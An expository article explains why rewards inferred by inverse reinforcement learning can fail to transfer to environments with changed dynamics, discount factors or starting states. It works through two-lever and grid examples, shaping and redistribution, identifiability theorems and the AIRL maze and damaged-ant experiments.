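# Transfer of Learned Rewards to Environments with Different Dynamics or Actions

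## Why behaviour in one environment does not fix the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring the goals of an agent, such as a driver or a foraging bee, from its behaviour. The result is a reward, a rule that assigns numbers to situations or actions, with higher numbers for those the agent seeks. People who infer a reward usually mean to use it elsewhere, such as in a different vehicle, on a different road or under different rules. Reward transfer is the question of whether the reward still leads to the right behaviour there. Often it does not, because several rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well but lead to different actions once the environment changes.

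In reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward and a program finds, largely by trial, the behaviour that collects the most of it. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the same problem with input and output exchanged, so it infers a reward from behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to 1964, when the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether someone watching an optimal controller could recover the coefficients of its cost function. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s. One of them, Robert Lucas, argued in 1976 that people's decision rules shift when regulation shifts, so a model fitted to the old rules fails just when a government needs it to predict the effect of a new policy. Forecasting behaviour in the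 changed setting requires knowing the reward behind the rules.

### Environments, policies and experts

An environment here is a decision problem that unfolds in steps, formally called a Markov decision process. It has a set of states the agent can be in, a set of actions available in each state, and a transition law that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. It also has a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total discounted reward.

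Authors variously define the reward as a function of a state, a state and an action, or a state, an action and the next state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) points out that this choice usually matters little to a designer setting up a task, because adding some auxiliary states converts one form into another. It does matter when somebody has to infer the reward from behaviour.

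Researchers call the observed agent the expert, and to work backwards from its behaviour they must suppose something about how that behaviour arises. The simplest supposition is that the expert follows an optimal policy. Such an expert typically uses a single action in each state and sticks to it over a wide range of rewards, so watching it reveals little. Much of the theory therefore supposes an entropy-regularised expert, who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus is a constant λ, the temperature, multiplied by the entropy of the policy, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is largest when the expert spreads its choices evenly. Cao and colleagues write the resulting behaviour in three lines:

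Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/λ)

Here T is the transition law, s′ is the next state, Q is the value of taking action a now and acting well afterwards, and V is the value of being in the state. The first line sums over next states, and the other two sum over actions. Better actions are more likely, and every action has nonzero probability. As λ falls towards zero, the expert becomes the ordinary maximiser. Adding a constant to the reward everywhere shifts all Q values equally and leaves the policy unchanged, so observing behaviour can at best identify the reward up to a constant.

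Suppose also that the observer has unlimited data. The frequency with which the expert takes each action in a state then converges to the expert's policy. The observer can recover the transition law by similar counting, provided the expert keeps returning to every state. If the reward is still uncertain after this, watching the expert longer in the same environment will not settle it.

### The original hope, and a warning

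Machine learning took up the problem after Russell (1998) set it out in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Arora and Doshi report Russell's argument for learning a reward rather than a policy. Even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the transition law, can make a copied policy useless, and there is no straightforward way to repair it. The reward can still be used after the change, because the learner can plan again with it. If the new environment contains extra states, the learner only needs to extend the reward to cover them. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) list among the field's motivations the presupposition that the reward is the most succinct and transferable definition of a task.

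In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, an early systematic treatment, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms for choosing one. Cao and colleagues describe the rule as choosing the reward that most sharply separates the expert's policy from the alternatives. This is a sensible tie-breaker, but the expert's behaviour gives no reason to favour that reward over the others in the set.

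The same two authors warned that a large set of rewards can fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits anything the expert might do. Cao and colleagues trace the observation that inferring a reward from behaviour is ill-posed to Russell's 1998 abstract, and Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with noticing that a reward of zero everywhere explains the data.

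A less obvious case from Cao and colleagues is a bigger problem for transfer. The reward is a fixed positive amount for the action the expert takes in each state and zero for any other action. The expert's policy is optimal under this reward too, but the reward only restates the policy, so in a new environment it has the same weakness that Russell saw in a copied policy.

Skalse and colleagues note that a constant reward can explain an expert's preference for some actions only if the expert may leave out others that are equally good. An entropy-regularised expert never does that. Given a constant reward and the same number of actions in every state, it would choose all of them equally often, so any visible preference rules the constant reward out. This assumption does not rule out the other incorrect rewards that fit the behaviour, as a very small example shows.

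### Two levers and two rooms

An agent stands at a start with two levers. Lever L leads to room A and lever R leads to room B. In either room there is nothing to decide, and the agent moves on to an end state where nothing further happens. The discount factor is 0.9 and the temperature is 1. Consider two possible rewards:

- The room reward pays 1 for being in room A and nothing for anything else.
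- The lever reward pays 0.9 for pulling L and nothing for anything else.

The room reward arrives one step after the expert pulls L, so at the start L is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and R is worth 0. The probability of L is exp(0.9) / (exp(0.9) + exp(0)) = 2.460 / 3.460, or 0.711. The lever reward arrives immediately, but L is still worth 0.9 and R is worth 0, so the probability of L is the same. Watching this expert in this environment, for however long, therefore gives an observer no reason to prefer one reward to the other.

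If the levers are rewired so that L leads to B and R leads to A, an expert with the room reward pulls R with probability 0.711, while an expert with the lever reward still favours L. Changing the discount factor also distinguishes the two rewards. With the original wiring and a discount factor of 0.5, L is worth only 0.5 under the room reward because that reward is delayed, and the probability of pulling L drops to 0.622. The lever reward involves no delay, so under it the probability of pulling L does not change.

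| Environment | Probability of L, room reward | Probability of L, lever reward |
|---|---|---|
| L to A, R to B, discount 0.9 | 0.711 | 0.711 |
| L to B, R to A, discount 0.9 | 0.289 | 0.711 |
| L to A, R to B, discount 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.711 |

Both rewards are plausible. One describes a person who likes room A, perhaps because it is warm, and the other describes a person who finds the left lever easier to reach. The entropy-regularised expert's behaviour shows how strong the preference is, which a strict maximiser's would not. Doubling the room reward would raise the probability of L to 0.858, and an observer who knows the entropy temperature would notice. But the observer cannot tell whether the expert prefers the lever itself or the room it leads to.

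The size of the resulting mistake depends on how one measures it. Arora and Doshi advise against comparing reward values directly, since quite different rewards can produce the same optimal policy and nearly identical ones can produce very different policies. Counting the states where two policies disagree is little better, because a single state may matter more than the rest. They recommend measuring the difference in value between the policies under the true reward. A similar measure is suboptimality, which is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best policy in the same environment.

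Suppose the room reward is the true one, but a machine learns the lever reward and maximises it without any randomness. In the source environment, where it learned the reward with the original wiring, the machine always pulls L, collects the full 0.9, and has a suboptimality of zero. In the target environment, where the learned reward is used with the wiring swapped, the machine still always pulls L but collects nothing, while the best policy collects 0.9. A perfect test result in the source environment therefore doesn't show that the learned reward will work in the target environment.

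### Potential shaping

The two rewards are related by a transformation that people who train agents were already using for a different purpose. A reward that pays only at the end of a long task gives a learner little guidance, so trainers add intermediate payments for progress, a practice they call reward shaping. Badly chosen payments distort the behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which payments one can add safely. Their answer was potential shaping. Choose any function Φ, the potential, that gives a number to each state (with zero at an end state), and add to each step the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one:

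R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Shaping does not change how the agent ranks courses of action, because the added terms cancel over a run of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the γΦ(s₁) terms cancel. Later terms cancel in the same way until only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot change where it starts, so the total reward for every course of action shifts by the same amount. Skalse and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the entropy-regularised expert. Shaping lowers Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action in a state, and a shift common to all actions does not change the policy.

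In the two-lever world, start from the room reward and give room A a potential of 1 and every other state a potential of 0. Moving from the start into A now earns an extra 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Leaving A for the end state earned 1 before, and the shaping adds 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which leaves nothing. The payment has moved one step earlier and shrunk by the discount factor on the way, to become 0.9 at the moment of the pull. While L leads to A and R leads to B, that is precisely the lever reward. (A potential of −1 at A makes the opposite journey, from the lever reward back to the room reward.)

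### Why a harmless change does harm

Ng and colleagues showed that shaping preserves an environment's optimal policies whatever its transition law. The lever reward is a shaped version of the room reward, yet the two lead to opposite behaviour after the rewiring, which seems to contradict that result.

The shaping formula produces a reward on transitions, here called the entry reward, which depends on the next state. It gives 0.9 for moving from the start into room A, whichever lever is pulled. If the wires are swapped, the entry reward rewards pulling R, because R now leads to A. The probability of R is 0.711, exactly as under the room reward, and the guarantee holds.

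To get from the entry reward to the lever reward, one has to average over next states:

r(s, a) = Σ T(s′|s, a) R(s, a, s′)

Cao and colleagues correctly note that averaging a reward over next states loses nothing in a fixed environment, since only an action's expected reward affects the expert's choice. This is why much of the literature defines rewards on states and actions. But the averaged reward depends on the transition law T. A reward for entering A becomes a reward for pulling L because of how L is currently wired, and the wiring may change.

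It is possible to write down exactly what goes wrong. Shape a reward with potential Φ, average it under the old law T, and use the result under a new law T′. The averaged reward then differs from a properly shaped one by

γ Σ [T(s′|s, a) − T′(s′|s, a)] Φ(s′)

This leftover is zero when the transition law has not changed or when the potential is the same in every state. In the swapped environment, it is 0.9 × (1 − 0) = +0.9 for L and 0.9 × (0 − 1) = −0.9 for R. The room reward gives R an advantage of 0.9 after the swap. The leftover shifts the balance by 1.8 in favour of L, so L has a net advantage of 0.9, which gives the probability of 0.711 in the table. A small change in the transition law produces a small leftover unless the potential is large.

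A change of discount factor is worse in one respect, because it can do harm even when the shaped reward has not been averaged and still depends on the next state. The shaping formula includes the discount factor, so a shaped reward is safe only at the discount factor for which it was computed. If the entry reward is carried from a discount factor of 0.9 to one of 0.5, it still gives 0.9 for going into A, although proper shaping would now give 0.5. The probability of L therefore stays at 0.711, while under the room reward it is 0.622.

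### Redistribution over next states

Averaging over next states discards information about their individual rewards. Skalse and colleagues use the term S′-redistribution, or redistribution over next states, for a change in these rewards that keeps the expected reward for each state and action the same under one transition law.

The idea is easiest to see when outcomes are random. Suppose that L leads to room A with probability 0.8 and to room B with probability 0.2, that rewards come only on arrival, and that R gives no reward. A reward of 1 for reaching A through L and 0 for reaching B gives L an expected value of 0.8. So does a reward of 0.8 for either room, and so does 0 for A and 4 for B, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Under all three, the expert pulls L with probability 0.690. Then the mechanism wears out, and L leads to A with probability 0.2 and to B with probability 0.8.

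| Payment after pulling L | Expected payment before | Probability of L before | Expected payment after | Probability of L after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in A, 0 in B | 0.8 | 0.690 | 0.2 | 0.550 |
| 0.8 in either room | 0.8 | 0.690 | 0.8 | 0.690 |
| 0 in A, 4 in B | 0.8 | 0.690 | 3.2 | 0.961 |

The last row describes an expert who wants to reach room B and accepts arriving in room A four times out of five. With the original mechanism, this expert behaves the same as one who wants to reach room A.

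When transitions are deterministic, redistribution cannot change the reward for the one outcome each action has, but it can assign any value to transitions that never happen. In the original two-lever world, L never leads to B and R never leads to A. The entry reward assigns 0 to L leading to B and 0.9 to R leading to A, while the lever reward assigns 0.9 and 0. The two rewards agree on every transition that can occur, so each is a redistribution of the other. After the levers are rewired, L always leads to B and R always leads to A, and the two rewards disagree on both transitions.

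Ng and colleagues showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than shaping or multiplication by a positive number may produce a suboptimal policy. An observer who watches the expert under one known transition law is making such an assumption, so redistribution can also leave the expert's behaviour unchanged. For an entropy-regularised expert in a fixed environment, Skalse and colleagues prove that shaping and redistribution together account for all of the ambiguity in the reward.

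Restricting the form of the reward in advance can remove some of the ambiguity. If the reward cannot depend on the next state, redistribution is no longer possible, as Skalse and colleagues observe, but shaping still is. When each action has a single certain outcome, the state and action determine the next state, so every potential yields a valid reward on states and actions. The lever reward is one of these. Restricting the reward to states alone would exclude it, and the observed 0.711 would then mean that room A is worth 1 more than room B. This reward correctly predicts the behaviour of a person who likes room A after the swap. However, the restriction is an assumption about the person, and the behaviour does not show whether it is true. If the person actually pulls L because of a sore right arm, the state-only reward gives R a probability of 0.711 after the swap, while the person keeps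 pulling L.

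## What a single environment can never settle

Watching an expert in one environment cannot fully determine the reward, because potential shaping and redistribution over next states leave the expert's behaviour unchanged. Whether this matters depends on what the reward is for, and Skalse and colleagues give a general test. They represent a source of data as a function f, which takes a reward and returns what an observer with unlimited data would see, such as the expert's policy. If R is the true reward, a learner that fits the data may settle on any reward R′ with f(R′) = f(R). They represent a use of the reward as another function, g, which returns what the user wants to compute, such as an optimal policy in a particular environment. The data are sufficient for that use only if any change to a reward that leaves f unchanged also leaves g unchanged.

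If a change to the reward leaves a quantity unchanged, it doesn't change anything computed from that quantity either. For example, redistribution leaves every Q value unchanged. If an expert's choices depend on the reward only through Q values, no observer can detect redistribution from those choices, however well or badly the expert chooses.

### What each kind of data leaves open

Suppose first that the expert takes only optimal actions and the observer sees every optimal action in every state. Skalse and colleagues prove that the observer then cannot detect any change to the reward that keeps the same actions optimal. To construct such a change, pick any number Ψ(s) as the new value of each state s. Give each optimal action an expected reward that, added to the expected discounted Ψ of the next state, equals Ψ(s). Give every other action any expected reward that makes this sum less than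 Ψ(s). The sum can be less by any amount, so the observer learns which actions are best but not how much worse the others are.

Knowing which actions are optimal in an environment is enough to compute an optimal policy there, but not to rank the other policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves this with a counting argument. There are finitely many possible sets of optimal actions but infinitely many ways for rewards to rank policies, so some rewards that rank policies differently must share the same optimal actions. The only exception is an environment with one state and two actions. The ranking matters because reinforcement learning often stops short of the optimum, and the user then depends on the reward to tell a good policy from a poor one.

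Entropy-regularised experts reveal more. As the previous section explained, observing one determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution. Skalse and colleagues prove the same for a Boltzmann-rational expert, which computes the ordinary optimal Q values and picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), so a larger β means fewer mistakes. Neither shaping nor redistribution changes the ranking of policies in the source environment, so a reward learned from either kind of expert is safe to use there.

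An observer can also learn a reward from a person's choices of the better of two pieces of behaviour. Skalse and colleagues assume that the person makes errors and chooses the second piece with probability exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)), where G is a piece's total discounted reward. If the person compares pieces of every length, including single transitions, the observer can recover the reward of every possible transition. If the person compares only complete runs from a starting state, the observer cannot detect shaping whose potential is the same at every starting state, or learn the reward of transitions that no run reaches.

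A judge who sometimes errs reveals more than a perfect one, because the frequency of errors shows how much two runs differ in value. With β = 1, the fallible judge picks the better run with probability 0.731 if the runs differ by 1 and 0.881 if they differ by 2, while the perfect judge picks it every time. If actions have random outcomes, knowing only the order of the runs is not enough. For example, a certain run worth 1 is better than an even chance of the worst run, worth 0, or the best run only if the best run is worth less than 2. The fallible judge's advantage depends heavily on errors that follow this exact formula, as Skalse and colleagues point out, and on unlimited data.

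The table shows what each source guarantees. The column for a new transition law assumes that the new law doesn't make any new transitions possible.

| What the observer sees | Undetected changes to the reward | Same environment | New transition law | New discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Any that keep the same actions optimal | Optimal policies | No guarantee | No guarantee |
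| Policy of an entropy-regularised or Boltzmann-rational expert | Shaping and redistribution | Ranking of all policies | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states; rewards of unreached transitions | Ranking of all policies | Ranking of all policies | No general guarantee |
| Noisy comparisons of pieces of any length | Rewards of impossible transitions | Ranking of all policies | Ranking of all policies | Ranking of all policies |

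### A new transition law

Engineers often train in a simulator whose transition law differs slightly from that of the real machine. Skalse and Abate prove that a small difference does not guarantee that a reward learned in the simulator will be only slightly wrong on the machine. Suppose the observer cannot detect redistribution under the source law, and the target law differs from it in at least one state and action. Then some reward fits the data perfectly but has different optimal policies from the true reward in the target environment.

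The proof uses two equations. The unknowns are the rewards for the possible next states, at a state and action where the two laws differ. The first equation sets their average under the source law to the value fixed by the data, and the second sets their average under the target law to any number we choose. The equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other. The target average can therefore be high enough to make a bad action look best, or low enough to make the best action look bad, and the observer has no evidence against either possibility.

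The unreliable lever of the previous section leads to room A with probability 0.8 and to room B with probability 0.2. The true reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, so the lever's average reward is 0.8. A reward of 36.8 for A and −143.2 for B gives the same average. If a little wear changes the probabilities to 0.79 and 0.21, the average falls to 0.79 under the true reward but to −1 under the other. If the second lever always gives a reward of 0, it is now the better choice under the incorrect reward, although the unreliable lever is still better under the true one.

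This reversal needs very large rewards, which must grow as the two laws get closer. If all rewards had to lie between −1 and 1, the same wear could move the learned average at most 0.025 from the true one. The theorem allows rewards of any size, so anyone who can justify a limit gets an approximate guarantee for small changes.

Skalse and Abate illustrate the theorem with a grid whose edges wrap around. In the source environment the floor is slippery, and an agent that aims right lands directly right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. The other three directions work the same way. In the target environment the agent always lands where it aims. The first reward gives 1 for any move that ends further right and −1 for any that ends further left. The second gives −1 for landing directly right and 2 for landing diagonally right, with the signs reversed on the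 left. On the slippery floor, aiming right earns an average of 1 under both rewards, aiming left earns −1, and aiming up or down earns 0. In the target environment, the best move is right under the first reward and left under the second.

They also measure the distance between two such rewards, which is 0 when the rewards rank all policies in the target environment the same way and 1, the maximum, when the rankings are opposite. Whatever policy the observer sees, some pairs of rewards that fit it have a distance arbitrarily close to 1. This is because a reward can average zero for every action under the source law but make some policies better than others under the target law. The observer cannot detect any multiple of such a reward added to the true reward. In the target environment, a large positive multiple outweighs the true reward in one direction, and a large negative multiple does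 so in the other.

Skalse and colleagues note that this freedom requires a reward that can depend on the next state. A reward defined on states and actions still has the shaping problem from the previous section. Restricting the reward to states alone is a stronger remedy, discussed in the next section.

### A new discount factor

The theorem for discount factors has the same form. If the observer cannot detect shaping at the source discount factor, no guarantee holds at any other discount factor, however close. The theorem requires only that the agent's action affects what happens next in at least one state. Otherwise the agent never has to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, and the discount factor cannot affect which policies are optimal.

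Skalse and Abate use an environment with three states, in which the agent can go directly from the start to the end or pass through a middle state. Suppose the true reward is 0.5 for entering the middle state and 0 otherwise, so the detour is better at any discount factor. Shaping this reward with a discount factor of 0.9 and a potential of −100 at the middle state and 0 elsewhere gives a reward of −89.5 for entering the middle state and 100 for leaving it. At a discount factor of 0.9, the detour is worth −89.5 + 90 = 0.5. At 0.89, it is worth −89.5 + 89 = −0.5, so the agent takes the direct route, which is worth 0.

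The general proof shapes a reward of zero by giving one state a potential of X. If γ₁ is the source discount factor and γ₂ the target one, the value of a policy in the target environment is

X(γ₁ − γ₂)n − pX

Here n is the expected discounted number of times the policy enters that state, and p is the probability of starting there. When γ₁ = γ₂, the shaping changes every policy's value by the same amount, so it is harmless. When they differ, policies that enter the state more often gain or lose value in proportion to X, which can be large enough to outweigh the true reward.

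### A new starting point

Shaping and redistribution preserve the ranking of policies when only the agent's starting state changes. As the previous section showed, shaping shifts the value of every policy equally when the starting state is fixed. Skalse and Abate extend this to a random start, where the shift is the average potential of the starting states, whatever their distribution. Redistribution doesn't change the value of any policy.

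This assumes that the observer knows what the expert does in every state. If the new starting point leads to states that the expert could never reach, the data do not limit the rewards there. Those rewards then depend mostly on the learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to choose some rewards over others that fit equally well. Runs by a strict maximiser cover fewer states, because it may avoid many that it could reach.

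### No guarantee does not mean certain failure

Both impossibility theorems assume unlimited data and a correct model of the expert, so more demonstrations of the same kind cannot overcome these limits. But the theorems describe the worst case, and a learner may still choose a reward that transfers well.

Another example from Skalse and Abate shows how an observer can pick the wrong reward function and still rank all policies correctly. Under one function, a certain action in state 1 gives a reward of 1 if the agent stays there and 0.5 if it moves to state 2. The other function swaps these two values, and both give zero for all other transitions. If the action leads to each state half the time, its expected reward is 0.75 under both functions, so an observer cannot tell them apart. If the probability of staying rises to 0.9, the expected rewards become 0.95 and 0.55. Both are still positive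 and all other transitions still give zero, so the two functions rank all policies the same way. The same is true under every other transition law.

Skalse and Abate also sketch a probabilistic version of their analysis. Suppose the true reward probably belongs to a restricted set, such as rewards that are zero almost everywhere, and the learner chooses from that set whenever one of its members fits the data. The guarantee then only has to hold within the set. Its strength depends on how good the reasons are for believing that the true reward is in the set.

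### A wrong model of the expert

So far we have assumed that the observer knows exactly how the expert turns a reward into behaviour. With human experts this is never quite true. For example, most methods assume that people discount the future exponentially, but a large body of behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate falls with delay, describes them better. Skalse and Abate ask which such mistakes are harmless. If the expert turns a reward R into behaviour g(R), but the observer assumes the map from rewards to behaviour is f, the observer infers a reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). The mistake is harmless if R′ is always equivalent to R for the intended use.

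The Boltzmann-rational model is enough to find optimal policies in the source environment whenever the real expert gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest probability, whatever the pattern of errors. To rank all policies correctly, the model can be wrong only about β, since doubling β has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every reward. The entropy-regularised model likewise tolerates only a wrong temperature, and the model of a strict maximiser tolerates no mistakes.

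Confusing the two noisy models can lead an observer to infer a reward with the wrong optimal policy. Skalse and Abate describe a traveller who can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with several connections. An entropy-regularised traveller allows for the chance of missing a connection and may take the direct train more often. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality would wrongly conclude that this traveller prefers the slower journey.

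An observer may also be wrong about the transition law or discount factor the expert used. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and the expert used 0.95. The mistake is harmless at a target discount factor only if data from both kinds of expert are sufficient there. But the target can equal at most one of the two values, and by the theorem on discount factors, data from an expert with a different value are not sufficient. The same argument works for transition laws. Skalse and Abate find that even mild errors in either can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

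Small errors about behaviour can also be serious. In the two-lever world of the previous section, an expert with a reward of 0.01 for room A pulls L with probability 0.502, and one with a reward of −0.01 does so with probability 0.498. These experts have opposite preferences but behave almost identically, so an error of half a percentage point can reverse the conclusion about which room an expert prefers. Skalse and Abate prove that such pairs exist for any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward.

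These are again worst cases, and the experimental evidence is less bleak. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), who found that wrong models of the expert can cause large errors in the reward, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. They also cite Viano and colleagues (2021), who proposed an algorithm meant to reduce the harm from mistakes about the transition law.

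### Telling preferences from mistakes

A learner that infers both the reward and the model of the expert from the same behaviour always faces degenerate solutions, which explain the behaviour but miss the person's preferences. This holds even if the learner favours the simplest combination of model and reward. Skalse and Abate report that Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved several impossibility theorems about this approach.

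Such solutions are easy to construct. One pairs a perfectly rational expert with a reward that only restates the policy, as described in the previous section. Another pairs a reward of zero with an expert who ignores rewards and follows this person's policy. A third pairs a reward of −1 for whatever the person does with an expert who always minimises reward. Preferring simple explanations does not help, because any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and these three add little to that. The true explanation must also specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, which can only make it longer.

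Observing the person in more environments would rule out some of these solutions, such as a reward that only restates what the person did in one of them. But two kinds of solution would remain however many environments were observed. One pairs a reward of zero with an expert who has the person's true reward and biases built in as fixed habits. The other pairs the true reward multiplied by −1 with an expert who reverses the sign of the reward and then acts as the person would. Both make exactly the same predictions as the truth in every environment, and the second adds little more than a minus sign.

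To rule these out, the observer needs information about how the expert makes decisions that does not come from the behaviour being explained. Findings from psychology could provide it. Skalse and Abate also mention Shah and colleagues (2019), who learned the model of the expert and the reward in separate steps and reported significant practical difficulties. Once the model of the expert is fixed, extra environments become much more useful, because each candidate reward must explain the behaviour under that one model. Skalse and colleagues expect data from several environments to reduce the remaining ambiguity.

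## A reward moved to a new maze and a damaged robot

Restricting the reward to states alone rules out rewards that only favour an action, such as the lever reward. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) built adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) around this restriction in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They learned a reward in one maze and reused it in a maze with a moved wall. They also learned a reward with a walking robot and reused it after damaging the robot's legs. Researchers have since disputed when and why the method works.

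### How AIRL learns a reward

AIRL trains a policy together with a discriminator, a classifier that takes a single step of behaviour and returns the probability that it came from the expert and not from the policy. The discriminator has a fixed form:

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / (exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a|s))

Here f is a learned function and π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes the action. Training repeats three steps:

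1. The current policy acts in the source environment and produces a batch of steps.
2. The algorithm adjusts f so that D moves towards 1 on the expert's steps and towards 0 on the policy's.
3. A standard reinforcement learning method improves the policy, using log D − log(1 − D) as the reward for each step.

Substituting the formula for D shows that the reward in step 3 equals f − log π(a|s). The second term is the entropy bonus with a temperature of 1, so the policy maximises f just as an entropy-regularised expert maximises the true reward. Training ends when the policy matches the expert and the discriminator cannot distinguish them. D is then one half everywhere, so f equals the logarithm of the expert's policy.

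If f can be any function of state and action, the learned f is useless for transfer. In the two-lever world, it is log 0.711 = −0.341 for L and log 0.289 = −1.241 for R. Like the lever reward, it is 0.9 higher for L than for R, no matter where L leads. Fu and colleagues call such a reward entangled with the dynamics (the transition law).

Their remedy is to build f from two parts, a reward term g and a shaping term h:

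f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The algorithm learns g and h together, and the user keeps g and discards h. In the two-lever world, the room reward fits, with g equal to 1 for room A and 0 elsewhere, and h equal to 1 for room A, 0 for room B and the end state, and 1.241 for the start. For pulling L, f is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 1.241 = −0.341, as the expert's behaviour requires. Here h equals the expert's state values V, so it accounts for the part of f that depends on the future.

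An earlier method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), also trains a policy against a discriminator, but its discriminator lacks this structure. When GAIL succeeds, its discriminator returns one half for every step, so GAIL produces a policy but no usable reward.

### Disentangled rewards

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled, relative to a true reward and a set of transition laws, if the two rewards have the same optimal policy under every law in the set. This is stricter than requiring transfer to a single target environment. The definition also allows no suboptimality, and they left extending it to allow some for future work.

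They prove two theorems for the case in which the true reward depends only on the state. If the learned reward also depends only on the state, and it reproduces the expert's policy in one environment that meets a certain condition, then it is disentangled for all transition laws. Conversely, a reward that is disentangled for all transition laws must depend only on the state. To prove the converse, they use a world much like the two levers, where a reward for choosing an action sends the agent to the bad state forever once the two actions swap destinations. A person's true reward can still depend on actions, as when someone dislikes pulling a stiff lever, and it remains that person's true reward under any transition law.

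The condition on the environment is called decomposability. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The condition holds if every state is linked to every other.

The two-lever world does not meet this condition. Rooms A and B are linked because the start leads to both, but nothing links them to the start or the end state. A state-only reward learned there therefore determines how the two rooms compare, but not how either compares with the end state. If the target environment has a third lever that leads straight to the end, the observer cannot predict whether the expert will pull it. Fu and colleagues note that an environment meets the condition if the agent can get from any state to any other and can also stay where it is, and that all their experimental environments meet it.

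### The maze and the ant

They first checked AIRL on small environments with 16 states, 4 actions and random transition laws. The true reward was 1 for acting in one particular state. The state-only version recovered this reward up to a constant, while a version whose reward could also depend on the action learned a shaped reward.

In the maze, a moving point had to reach a goal by going round a wall, on the left in the source environment and on the right in the target. The other test used the "ant", a simulated four-legged robot. The expert controlled an undamaged ant running forwards, and for the target environment the researchers disabled and shrank two of its front legs. In both tests they discarded the source policy and trained a new one on the learned reward in the target environment. For comparison, they trained a policy there on the true reward and also reused GAIL's policy without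 further training. The table gives average scores over five runs, and higher is better.

| What the agent uses in the target environment | Maze with moved wall | Ant with damaged legs |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL reward, states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward, states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL policy, reused directly | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. Because the state-action reward only encoded the expert's behaviour, it led the agent along its old route, which the wall now blocked, and did slightly worse than reusing a policy.

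The ant trained on the state-only reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait the expert had never shown. None of the other demonstration-based methods in the table moved the ant forwards. Still, training on the state-only reward reached only about 41% of the score reached by training on the true reward. Both policies were trained with the same optimisation method, so the optimiser alone doesn't explain the gap.

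Fu and colleagues also tested GAN-GCL, an older adversarial method that evaluates whole runs instead of single steps. It scored about −40 in the maze and −44 on the ant, whether or not its reward could depend on actions. It had already performed poorly in the source environments, so these scores are weak evidence about transfer.

In all methods of this kind, the reward only has to correct the current policy during training, so it can lose the signals that guided earlier, less skilled policies. A new policy also starts out unskilled and needs those signals. Fu and colleagues reduced the problem by training the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one.

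### When one environment identifies a state-only reward

Cao and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition for identifying a reward that does not depend on the action, which generalises results of Fu and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues (2021). The reasoning starts from their formula for every reward that fits an entropy-regularised expert. For any choice of state values v, exactly one reward fits:

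r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

If the reward does not depend on the action, the right-hand side must be the same for any two actions a and b in the same state. Subtracting one from the other gives

γ Σ [T(s′|s, a) − T(s′|s, b)] v(s′) = λ [log π(a|s) − log π(b|s)]

The observer knows everything in these equations except v. The differences between transition probabilities form a matrix with one row for each state and pair of actions. The equations determine v up to a constant exactly when the rank of this matrix, the number of independent rows, is one less than the number of states. The observer then also knows the reward up to a constant and can use it with any transition law or discount factor.

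When every action has only one possible outcome, each row contains a 1 for one state and a −1 for another, so it links two states. The rank is high enough exactly when these links connect all the states, which is the decomposability condition of Fu and colleagues. When outcomes are random, decomposability does not guarantee a high enough rank.

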